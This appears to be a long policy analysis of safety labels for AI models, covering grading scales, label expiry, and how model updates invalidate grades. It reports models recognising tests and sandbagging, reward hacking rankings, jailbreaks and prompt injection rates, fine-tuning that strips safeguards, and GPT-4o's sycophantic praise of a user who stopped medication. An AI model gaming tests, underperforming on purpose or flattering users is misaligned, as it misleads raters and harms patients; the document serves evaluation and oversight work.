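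AILuminate's baseline moves too. As small open models get safer, the reference rate falls, and a model with the same failure rate gets a worse grade. Progress in AI therefore makes AILuminate's scale stricter and the jailbreak scale more lenient. A label that used either would have to give the date of the baseline, or a hospital comparing a 2026 label with a 2028 one would draw the wrong conclusion. The jailbreak ratings are probably most useful for triggering reviews. A scheme could require the rater to review a model's label whenever someone reports a critical jailbreak for that model.

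### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. The International AI Safety Report warns that some models can now distinguish the two and change their behaviour accordingly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them, "we are losing the ability to evaluate them".

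Intermediate versions of GPT-6 Astra picked up a clue from the way OpenAI had built its protein test, and the model could underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to. Both findings give some reason for concern. Neither shows that Astra cheats on safety tests unprompted, but a rater can't assume that a model will miss clues in a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a grade. Let r be the failure rate in everyday use and d the share of test prompts that the model recognises and answers perfectly. The rater then measures a failure rate of (1 − d) × r. On the specimen label's scale, a model that fails 4% of the time in everyday use should get a C. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the rater measures 0.8% and awards a B. Using 100,000 prompts would reduce the margin of sampling error to about 0.06 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be one-fifth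 of the everyday rate.

A model's ability to recognise tests affects the grades for some hazards more than others. A model that recognises a test can choose to refuse a request for a weapon, but it can't use that recognition to work out a correct drug dose, though it may take more care. A grade for false statements should therefore be more reliable than one for misuse. Short artificial prompts like AILuminate's are probably also easier to recognise as tests than a real referral letter. In tests of dangerous capability, the concern is instead that the model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

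Raters can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but the absence of such remarks proves little, since a model may notice without writing it down. A better check is to compare failure rates on obviously artificial prompts with those on disguised ones. If a model does much better on the artificial prompts, the rater should at least base the grade on the disguised ones. The hospital can run a small version of this comparison itself by mixing a few old cases into the normal flow of letters.

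Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. That makes them less likely to plan a lasting deception of raters. But a model doesn't need a long-term goal to behave better when a prompt looks like a test, and Mallen also said it is very hard to learn much from tests about behaviour in other settings.

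### Separate grades for separate hazards

The easiest concession to the sceptics is to grade each hazard separately. AILuminate's overall grade pools all 12,000 answers, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose the reference fails 1% of the time on every hazard, while a model fails 0.5% of the time on eleven hazards and 5% on suicide and self-harm. The model fails 0.875% of the time overall, so it is graded Good. But it is Poor on suicide and self-harm, the hazard that matters most to a hospital using it to answer patients at night.

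The specimen label for Heron 2 avoids this by using the lowest hazard grade as the overall one, but that rule can give a safe model a low grade by chance. A model exactly as safe as the reference on all 12 hazards has about an 8% probability of failing 15 or more of the 1,000 prompts for any given hazard and dropping to Fair. If the results are independent, the probability that this happens on at least one of the 12 hazards is about 64%. The more hazards a rater tests, the more likely a sound model is to get a bad overall grade, and a developer could reduce that risk by paying for fewer tests. The label would be better without an overall grade.

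The latest large comparison has no single winner. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for developers, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks on 1 December. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places on reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on prompt injection. Attackers took control of it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and the hospital could use the prompt injection result directly.

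Fair grades also have to account for unhelpfulness. A model that refuses every question would be rated Excellent on AILuminate but would be useless to a patient who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. A label could report separate scores for dangerous answers and needless refusals, as Scale AI's *Fortress* does by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one.

### Grades for particular uses

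Splitting the grade by hazard doesn't answer the objection that harm depends on use. To answer it, Judd and McGregor would test each use separately. A rater would list the hazards of that use, build automated tests for them, and have experts summarise the results. The rater would then condense the summary into different labels for different users and study which versions lead people to accurate conclusions. For software that screens job applicants, the rater would submit identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and measure the difference in scores, rather than ask whether the software was "fair".

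This is a good method, but it is still unproven. Judd and McGregor began assessing four uses in November 2023, and their paper describes work in progress and reports no results. The method would also be expensive. Testing 12 hazards in 20 uses, with 1,000 prompts each, takes 240,000 prompts for every configuration of every model. Automated judges could handle the volume, but people would still have to write realistic prompts and check the judges. Labels for individual patients would raise a privacy problem, because a patient with an eating disorder would have to disclose it to get the right warning.

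A compromise that takes less work is to grade each hazard once, in a stated configuration, and publish a short guide to which hazards matter for which uses. The hospital would look at false statements, self-harm and prompt injection, while a marketing agency might care more about defamation. Each would still have to test its own cases, but the grade can at least be published with its context. MLCommons' rules already require anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to give the language, the benchmark version, the system and the date they looked it up. MLCommons (2026) is also planning an AILuminate Risk Label, as part of a wider assurance programme, which could show buyers these details.

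This compromise works least well for misuse by skilled attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no test can show a model is safe from misuse, because every model can be misused. Tests can still measure how hard misuse is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost estimate is easier to interpret than a letter grade, and it doesn't imply that any model is safe.

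### Ranges, and "not gradable" as a result

When a test can't separate two grades, the label could show both. The model with 14 failures in 1,000 would be labeled "Good to Fair", and a cautious buyer would plan for Fair. This is less tidy than a single grade, but it would stop a developer from advertising a lead that came from luck on a few prompts.

Two models' ranges can overlap even when one model is very probably safer. Suppose the second model offered to the hospital fails 25 of the same 1,000 prompts. Its range is about 1.7% to 3.7%, which overlaps with the first model's 0.8% to 2.3%, so a buyer might conclude that the two are equally good. A rater can also compare the results prompt by prompt. If both models failed on 11 of the same prompts, the first failed alone on 3 and the second alone on 14. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen only about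 1 time in 80, so the first is very probably safer. A rater that tests competing models should publish this direct comparison as well as the ranges.

Sometimes the rater doesn't know what grade to give. SecureBio agreed to five working days for testing Astra before its release and got four, according to NPR, although at least 20 are often necessary under a standard that several evaluators have adopted. It narrowed its assessment. A label should mark the hazards SecureBio had to drop as "not gradable: too little time". "Not gradable" would also suit a result whose range covers three grades, a hazard with no accepted test, or a model that behaved much better on obvious tests than on disguised ones.

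Buyers would need to read "not gradable" as missing evidence, not as a pass or a fail. The label should also distinguish it from a provider's refusal to be graded. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results, and a buyer may well judge that differently from a test that failed for technical reasons. A developer that expects a D would prefer "not gradable", so the rater should have to give the reason and say what it would need to assign a grade. A label with a B for prompt injection, a B to C for false statements and "not gradable" for self-harm would be more useful to the hospital than an overall C, because the hospital would know to have its own psychiatrists test the model before any patient used it at night.

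## How long a grade stays true

Even if Alder AI never changes heron-2-0914 or its filters after 1 October, the C on its label can stop being true before the label expires in March. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses "temporal validity" to mean the period in which an audit result still describes the audited system. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, which assumes that the software behaves much the same all year. Facchini mostly studies models that providers alter or retire, whereas heron-2-0914 stays the same in this example.

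### What changes when the model doesn't

The most obvious reason a grade stops being true is that people find new ways around a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. Another model, released six months later, had stronger safeguards, but an expert still got around them with a new method after more than 7 hours of work.

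These figures measure expert effort, not time on the market, so a rater can't work out an expiry date from them. Dated cases are more useful, and Claude Fable 5 is one. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way past one of its cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

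Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with essentially the same model behind a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also stops some legitimate coding requests. A label issued at launch would have been in doubt within three days. The new filter might then have restored the grade for misuse but worsened the score for needless refusals.

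Whether the grade should have changed is debatable. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass may have given attackers little that they didn't already have. If so, it would score low for capability gain on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks. The government evidently took the bypass more seriously. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic said at the time that the industry had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. A label that became void after "a serious jailbreak" would lead to the same dispute unless the scheme defined the term in advance.

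Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the model's grade for misuse is unlikely to recover if it falls.

Testers also get better at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A capability rating based on the lower score would have been wrong from the start rather than out of date, but the buyer would have been misled either way.

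New tools can raise the danger too. In late 2024, the best software built by outsiders around models raised success on a standard programming test by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic setup. For the hospital, the bigger risk is probably connecting the model to patient records, because instructions hidden in a referral letter could then get it to leak those records.

A model that doesn't change can also become outdated. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug in November, a discharge letter that would have been correct in October is now wrong. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the model current prescribing guidance, but then somebody has to check that guidance as part of the system.

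Finally, a grade for added danger compares a model with others, so it can change as they improve. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An ability that makes a model unusually dangerous today could therefore be free to download before a one-year label expires. The model's grade would then improve, as jailbreak ratings do when free tools catch up.

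### A date, a set of conditions, or constant monitoring

An expiry date is the simplest protection against all this. It works even if nobody notices a problem, and even on a printed label in a purchasing file. But it doesn't respond to events, so a label can be wrong for months before it expires, or expire while the grade is still accurate.

Conditions of validity, such as those on the Heron 2 label, can void a label sooner. Brundage and colleagues propose flagging or downgrading the certificate after a material change, until someone has reviewed it. This works well for "same filter set", which the developer can check, but less well for "no better attack exists", because the attacker may be the only person who knows of one.

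Continuous monitoring should find problems earlier, but it requires lasting access and staff. Brundage and colleagues propose "living assessments", in which auditors would check each thing according to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor the model's behaviour and settings. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to small changes, and acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how big a change should require recertification.

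Monitoring that only compares a model's current settings with yesterday's will miss a serious new attack published overnight, because the model itself hasn't changed. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, addresses this with scheduled challenges, in which someone independently retests the safeguards and the monitoring itself. It combines these with calendar reviews, continuous monitoring and reassessment after particular events, so evaluators don't have to keep rerunning every test. The benefits of its monitoring plan are still a hypothesis, but scheduled challenges seem essential for a misuse grade.

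*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly treats robustness as a conclusion that auditors have to keep up to date, since new threats can weaken old evidence. One practitioner consulted for the paper wanted auditors to state what was out of scope. This would help a buyer see that a label based on last year's attacks is little evidence of robustness to this year's.

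The most intensive option is to station evaluators at the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the pace of AI progress probably justifies this already. Like the American hazard-scale proposal, it cites examiners stationed at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Evaluators who spend years beside a developer's staff may become less independent, so colleagues who work elsewhere could periodically review their findings.

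### How often a label would be wrong

A simple model shows how much the choice of term matters. Suppose events that would change a grade arrive at random, at an average rate of r per day. The chance that none has happened by day t is exp(−rt). Averaged over a term of T days, the share of the term in which the label is out of date is:

1 − (1 − exp(−rT))/(rT)

The table assumes one such event every 60 days on average, so r = 1/60. The costs are based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and assume the rater repeats the whole audit each time.

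| Term | Share of term out of date | Chance of being out of date on the last day | Cost of ratings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 39% | $3.7 million to $7.3 million |
| 90 days | 48% | 78% | $1.2 million to $2.4 million |
| 182 days, as on the Heron 2 label | 69% | 95% | $0.6 million to $1.2 million |
| 1 year | 84% | Over 99% | $0.3 million to $0.6 million |

The 60 days are only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the grade was correct when issued, that the rate never changes, that no later event restores the old grade, and that nobody revokes the label. The constant rate is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Attackers have the most reason to work on a model just after its launch, so a new model's first label may go out of date faster than its second.

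The formula also holds only if the tests took place on the day of issue, but an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks. If the test results are already 30 days old at issue, a 90-day label is out of date for 69% of its term instead of 48%. The term should therefore start from the date of the tests.

Keeping the share below 10% would require a term of about 13 days, which is shorter than the audit. Shortening the term therefore can't solve the problem by itself, however much the developer is willing to pay.

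Different hazards could have different terms, though. Suppose events that affect the grade for false statements happen only once a year on average, because they don't depend on attackers. A 90-day grade would be out of date for 11% of its term, and a one-year grade for 37%. A rater could reasonably give false statements a longer term than misuse and save money on repeat tests.

Revocation helps if the rater notices the events. Suppose the rater withdraws a label one week after any event it notices. The next table shows how much of the time a displayed label would be out of date, again assuming one event every 60 days.

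| Term | Rater notices every event | Rater notices half of events | Rater notices none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10% | 30% | 48% |
| 1 year | 10% | 50% | 84% |

The expiry date hardly matters if the rater detects every event, but a shorter term helps a lot if the rater misses half of them. With perfect detection, however, the one-year label would stay on display for only about 67 days on average, and the hospital would have no valid label for the rest of the year unless someone paid for another rating.

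### Why other certificates last as long as they do

Existing schemes have very different terms:

| Scheme | Longest term | When the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Web security certificates | 200 days since March 2026, falling to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 | Browsers warn users or block the site |
| Euro NCAP car safety stars | The rest of a three-year rating period, plus two more periods | Newly built cars become "unrated" |
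| EU AI Act certificates for high-risk systems | Four or five years, depending on the kind of system | Renewal requires reassessment |

A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum term from 398 days in stages. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the stages. The four browser makers and 25 issuers voted in favour, and five issuers abstained.

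The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues for shorter certificate lifetimes, and its reasons apply closely to safety labels. A certificate is accurate when issued, but the facts behind it are more likely to have changed the older it gets. Revocation is an unreliable remedy. Issuers have to revoke some certificates within 24 hours but often fail to, and a browser that checks whether a certificate has been revoked may get a late answer or none. The browser can read the expiry date from the certificate itself. A hospital manager with a saved copy of the Heron 2 label is in much the same position. The expiry date is on the page, but to find out whether the grade has been withdrawn, the manager would have to remember to look up entry 0147 in the rater's register.

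The 47-day limit does not mark a threshold. In a meeting recorded by the CA/Browser Forum (2025), Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the ballot, explained that each reduction in certificate lifetime brings the same kind of benefit to more certificates. The staleness formula also has no point at which a label suddenly becomes safe to rely on.

The Taiwanese certificate issuer TWCA accepted that shorter terms reduce risk but thought the cut from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It argued that nobody could show users how dangerous 100 days would be, and that sites without automated renewal might give up encryption, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The second objection is stronger for safety labels, because computers can renew a web certificate in moments, while a new rating takes skilled people weeks. A developer that had to buy eight ratings a year might prefer to sell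 its model without a label.

Label schemes should also copy the ballot's limit on how old the checks behind a new certificate can be. For checks of who controls a domain name, that limit will fall from 398 days to 10. Without such a limit, an issuer could keep issuing new certificates based on old checks, and a rater could likewise "renew" a label by changing the date without testing anything.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, can let its ratings last much longer. Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) sets a term of between six and nine years, depending on when in the three-year period the car was assessed, though Euro NCAP's advice to buyers simply gives six. Long terms make sense partly because a full set of tests costs several hundred thousand euros and usually needs at least six cars, four of which are destroyed. More importantly, the forces in a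 crash don't change from year to year the way attacks on a model do.

The programme adds a cheap check between the expensive tests. Every 12 months, the manufacturer has to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP suspends the rating or may discontinue it. A similar confirmation would suit an AI label, but it should come with a new round of attack testing, because a model can become easy to jailbreak without changing.

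The EU's terms look too long for frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 44* allows certificates from independent assessors to last up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law and up to four years for other high-risk uses, but doesn't explain these limits. If an event that makes a label out of date happens every 60 days, a four-year label would be out of date for 96% of its term. A four-year certificate issued when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would last until November 2026.

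The long terms are less alarming because the assessor can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements. The provider can prevent this by fixing the problem within a set deadline, and it can appeal. But this safeguard depends heavily on someone noticing the problem. There is also little experience to learn from yet, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

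### When the scale itself gets old

A grade can also lose its meaning when too many products reach the top. This happened to the EU energy label, which added A+, A++ and A+++ above the original A as appliances improved. An A+ refrigerator sounded excellent but was among the less efficient new models. In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators and several other appliances, and initially left the top class almost empty. A refrigerator previously rated A+++ could become a C without using any more electricity.

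The EU's 2017 regulation on energy labelling tries to prevent a repeat. The Commission must review whether to rescale a label once it estimates that 30% of the products sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B, and expects further technical progress. New scales are meant to last at least ten years. Frontier AI models would probably fill the top classes much sooner.

Euro NCAP keeps five stars as its maximum rating but makes them harder to earn every three years. Each rating shows which year's requirements applied, so buyers can see that five stars from 2026 were harder to earn than five stars from 2020. Cars already on the road keep their old ratings, but Euro NCAP recommends that companies buy five-star cars whose ratings are no more than three years old.

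Buyers can easily overlook the date of a safety rating. Fleet Auto News, an Australian trade publication, warns fleet managers that a policy of buying only five-star cars is worthwhile only if it also refers to the year. The popular Toyota Prado lost its valid rating in January 2023 because no new version had been tested within six years. ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, introduced the six-year limit to make ratings easier to compare, according to WhichCar.

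A label for AI models would need a rule for changing its scale, as well as a date for the scale. Suppose Quayside adds a hundred new attacks to its test and Heron 2's grade for prompt injection falls from B to C. The hospital would want to know whether the model has become more vulnerable to attacks that criminals now use or whether the rater has just raised the pass mark. Publishing the grade on both the old and new scales for a few months would answer this. A change of scale shouldn't by itself trigger revocation, since the old grade remains true on the old scale.

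### When a label expires on a running model

Neither the browser rule nor the crash-test rule suits a model that is already in use. If the hospital had to switch off its night-time service on the expiry date, as the browser rule would require, patients might lose help for no good reason. If it could keep the old grade indefinitely, as a car does, the expiry date would not protect patients already using the service.

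According to aicentral's *Grounded*, the government order that led to Fable 5's suspension arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 9:59 pm requests to the model returned errors that pointed users to Opus 4.8. A hospital running its service on Fable 5 would have had less than five hours to change models. A hospital that relies on a model should therefore test a replacement in advance and check that the replacement has its own valid label.

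A sensible scheme would distinguish a grade that nobody has checked recently from one that somebody has found to be wrong. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Status | What it means | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | Nobody has confirmed the grade within the term | Add no new uses, rerun its own tests, and within 30 days either change models or record why it is keeping this one |
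| Suspended | The rater is investigating a specific problem | Have staff check every output the problem could affect, or pause that use |
| Revoked | The rater has found that the grade no longer holds | Stop the affected use as soon as a safe replacement is running |

These duties should also depend on the hazard. If the grade for false statements expires, doctors who already check every discharge letter can keep using the model with extra care. The service that answers patients at night has no such check, so the hospital should give it a shorter deadline. If only the grade for weapons-related misuse expires, the hospital has little reason to stop either service.

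### When no rater is free

Short terms require many raters. If a team takes six weeks per rating, it can complete about eight a year, enough to keep only two models supplied with 90-day labels. When several developers release models in the same month, some labels will expire while models wait to be rated again.

Automatic renewal would be the worst response, because a developer could benefit from an overworked rater. Letting every label lapse would be more honest, but it might push the hospital toward a worse model that happened to be reviewed sooner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests reviews of flexible length where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, though it says these would be much less thorough.

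A label scheme could allow one 30-day extension if the rater had rerun its automated tests and no trigger had occurred. The label should then read "extended, full assessment pending". If the automated tests caught nothing, the chance that the grade was out of date would rise from 78% on day 90 to 86% on day 120 in the example above, so a second extension would be hard to justify. After the 30 days, the label should expire with a note that no rater was available. The hospital could then distinguish this developer from one that had chosen not to have its model retested.

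## What happens to a label when the model changes

A 90-day label offers little protection if the developer changes the model on day 10. Developers update hosted models often, and the product name usually stays the same. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes research by The Future Society, a non-profit, on 143 updates that five large developers recorded between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that about 61% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or capabilities, while fewer than 5% were mainly about safety. The 61% figure reflects potential risk rather than observed harm, and many of the updates made the models better.

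A small update can still do a lot of damage. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. CNN reported that when one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, the model replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

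OpenAI later explained that it had combined several training changes, one of which gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched it.

A hospital using that model to answer patients at night would have had good reason to worry. Yet a label like the one for Heron 2 might not have changed, because its rater tested for misuse, false statements and prompt injection, and praising a patient for stopping their pills is not clearly any of these. Re-rating a model after an update finds only the faults that the rater tests for. Labels would have worked better for the rollback, because once OpenAI restored the earlier snapshot, its grade would have applied again.

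### The kinds of change

| Change | What happens | Possible effect at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Almost anything, including a new tone |
| Quantization | The developer or host stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs more cheaply | A few more wrong doses |
| System prompt | The developer rewrites the standing instructions | A different reply to a suicidal patient |
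| Filters | The developer blocks more or fewer requests and answers | Refusal of a legitimate question about an overdose |
| Routing | The service sends some requests to another model | Worse answers at busy times |
| Tools | Someone connects the model to a search engine or to records | New places for an attacker to hide instructions |
| Fine-tuning by the deployer | The hospital trains the model on its own documents | Better letters but possibly weaker safeguards |

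*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that current rules mostly deal with a model's weights, while many changes happen in the software around them. So a customer who has pinned a model snapshot may still get a different filter or system prompt from one week to the next.

The hospital could also invalidate its own label without noticing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may keep more of their safeguards. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on old discharge letters should not assume that the grade for misuse still applies.

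### What developers disclose about updates

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. They scored nine developers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog covers changes in behaviour as well as new launches. They also scored seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models for customers, on four other questions. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody scored the developers a second time, so a difference of a point or two means little.

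The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta the fewest with 8, partly because Meta restricted access to its service during some of the study. The scores are less informative than the pattern in the answers:

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in the model's identifier | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
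| List which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders confirm that the system they serve is the one they evaluated | 0 |

Most developers publish test results, and several publish many. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could pin the dated version "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores.

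Anthropic came closest to solving this. It gives its recent models fixed identifiers, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a cautious way to measure danger, but those figures don't describe the product. Customers also must trust Anthropic that the weights, filters and system prompt they receive match the ones it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that offers proof of this.

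Aliases are a bigger problem. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months the name covered ten documented releases, or about one every two months. A six-month label for "deepseek-chat" would have applied to about three different models. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, but only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both numbers) document how the behaviour of an existing version has changed, and only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

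The same model can also differ between hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. A label should therefore name the host as well as the snapshot.

Outsiders could look for silent updates by regularly running the same tests, but six of the nine developers have terms that ban or may discourage this. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright, although it had the highest score in percentage terms. The other five have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall chose to count as restrictions too. They propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. Even without one, a label scheme could require developers to permit such testing as a condition of getting a label.

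### Tying the label to what customers receive

The hosting company Replicate already has most of what is needed to tie an evaluation to a specific model version. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records the hash can later check that a version is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that developers could tie evaluations to snapshots and simply haven't provided a way to do it.

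A hash could probably identify the version of a model that a label applies to, since a developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights. But a hash only covers the files that go into it, so these would have to include the weights, their numerical precision, the default system prompt, the filter settings and the list of tools. Routing is harder to include because the service decides it separately for each request. The developer could instead report which bundle of files was used for each response.

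Suppose Alder AI returned such a code with every reply from Heron 2. The hospital's software could compare it with the code on the label and warn staff when the two differed. This would catch an honest developer's unannounced change within minutes, but a dishonest developer could keep sending the old code. The label would still need a rater who could check that the servers run the right files or compare the statistical signatures of the tested and served models, which auditors would do at AAL-2.

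Pinning a snapshot also works only while the developer keeps it running. If Alder plans to retire heron-2-0914 in February, a label due to expire in March should show the February date instead.

### Deciding when a change matters

A new rating for every change would be unworkable, as some changes are as trivial as a corrected spelling in the system prompt. Rules for regulators mostly use words such as "material" or "substantial" without defining them precisely. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

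| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than an agreed limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing time or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

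The authors leave any numerical limits for others to set. They expect developers to resist because clear limits add costs and leave them less free to update models quietly.

Their component trigger looks the most useful for labels because it depends on whether somebody changed a part, which leaves no score to argue about. The drift trigger seems too weak. The GPT-4o update might well have set it off, since the model's tone changed so noticeably, but that would only have required updating the documentation. Drift should at least lead to a quick retest of the hazards on the label.

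Developers who know the test prompts could also game the triggers by training a model to keep its answers to those prompts steady while its other behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, but admit that neither would end the problem.

A developer can also avoid a trigger by accident if each version is compared with the one before. Suppose a model fails 2% of its tests for false statements, a C on the Heron 2 scale, and every monthly update raises that rate by 15%. A trigger set at a 25% increase over the previous version would never go off. After the seventh update the model's grade should be a D, and after the twelfth it would fail 10.7% of the time. If the rater instead compared each version with the snapshot it graded, the trigger would go off at the second update.

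A weekly drift check with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. It would therefore be unfair to suspend a label after a single alarm, but reasonable to run a larger test.

### What existing rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, has the most complete rules on updates. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must explain to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions serve much the same purpose as a label's conditions of validity.

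The developer has to update its report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples include:

- one of those conditions has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will
- people use the model differently, or have built it into different systems
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
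- new evidence or better test methods cast doubt on the earlier assessment

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish a full new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The other cases only require an update within a reasonable time. The developer must normally send the Office the new report, with a changelog, a version number and a date, within five business days of the report's approval. A developer's most capable models also need a new report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will be out within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

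Copying the rule on deliberate changes would be a good start for a label scheme. But the reports go to the Office, and developers have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also uses "model" more broadly than a label should. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that everything a developer builds on the same large training run belongs to one model's lifecycle. This broad definition suits a regulator, because it stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming an update, but a buyer needs to tell the versions apart.

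Developers have their own triggers too. Most of those below come from the safety policies that METR compiled in December 2025.

| Policy | What leads to new testing or analysis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | Four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly |
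| OpenAI, 2025 | A significant change in how it deploys a model, or a small update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Microsoft | At least every six months, for models the policy covers |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fourfold rule in its section on timing and relies on judgement instead. Anthropic still schedules its periodic risk reports by date, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as covering all publicly deployed models. Anthropic also promises either to keep the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next risk report. A buyer might therefore not learn that a filter has been weakened until months later.

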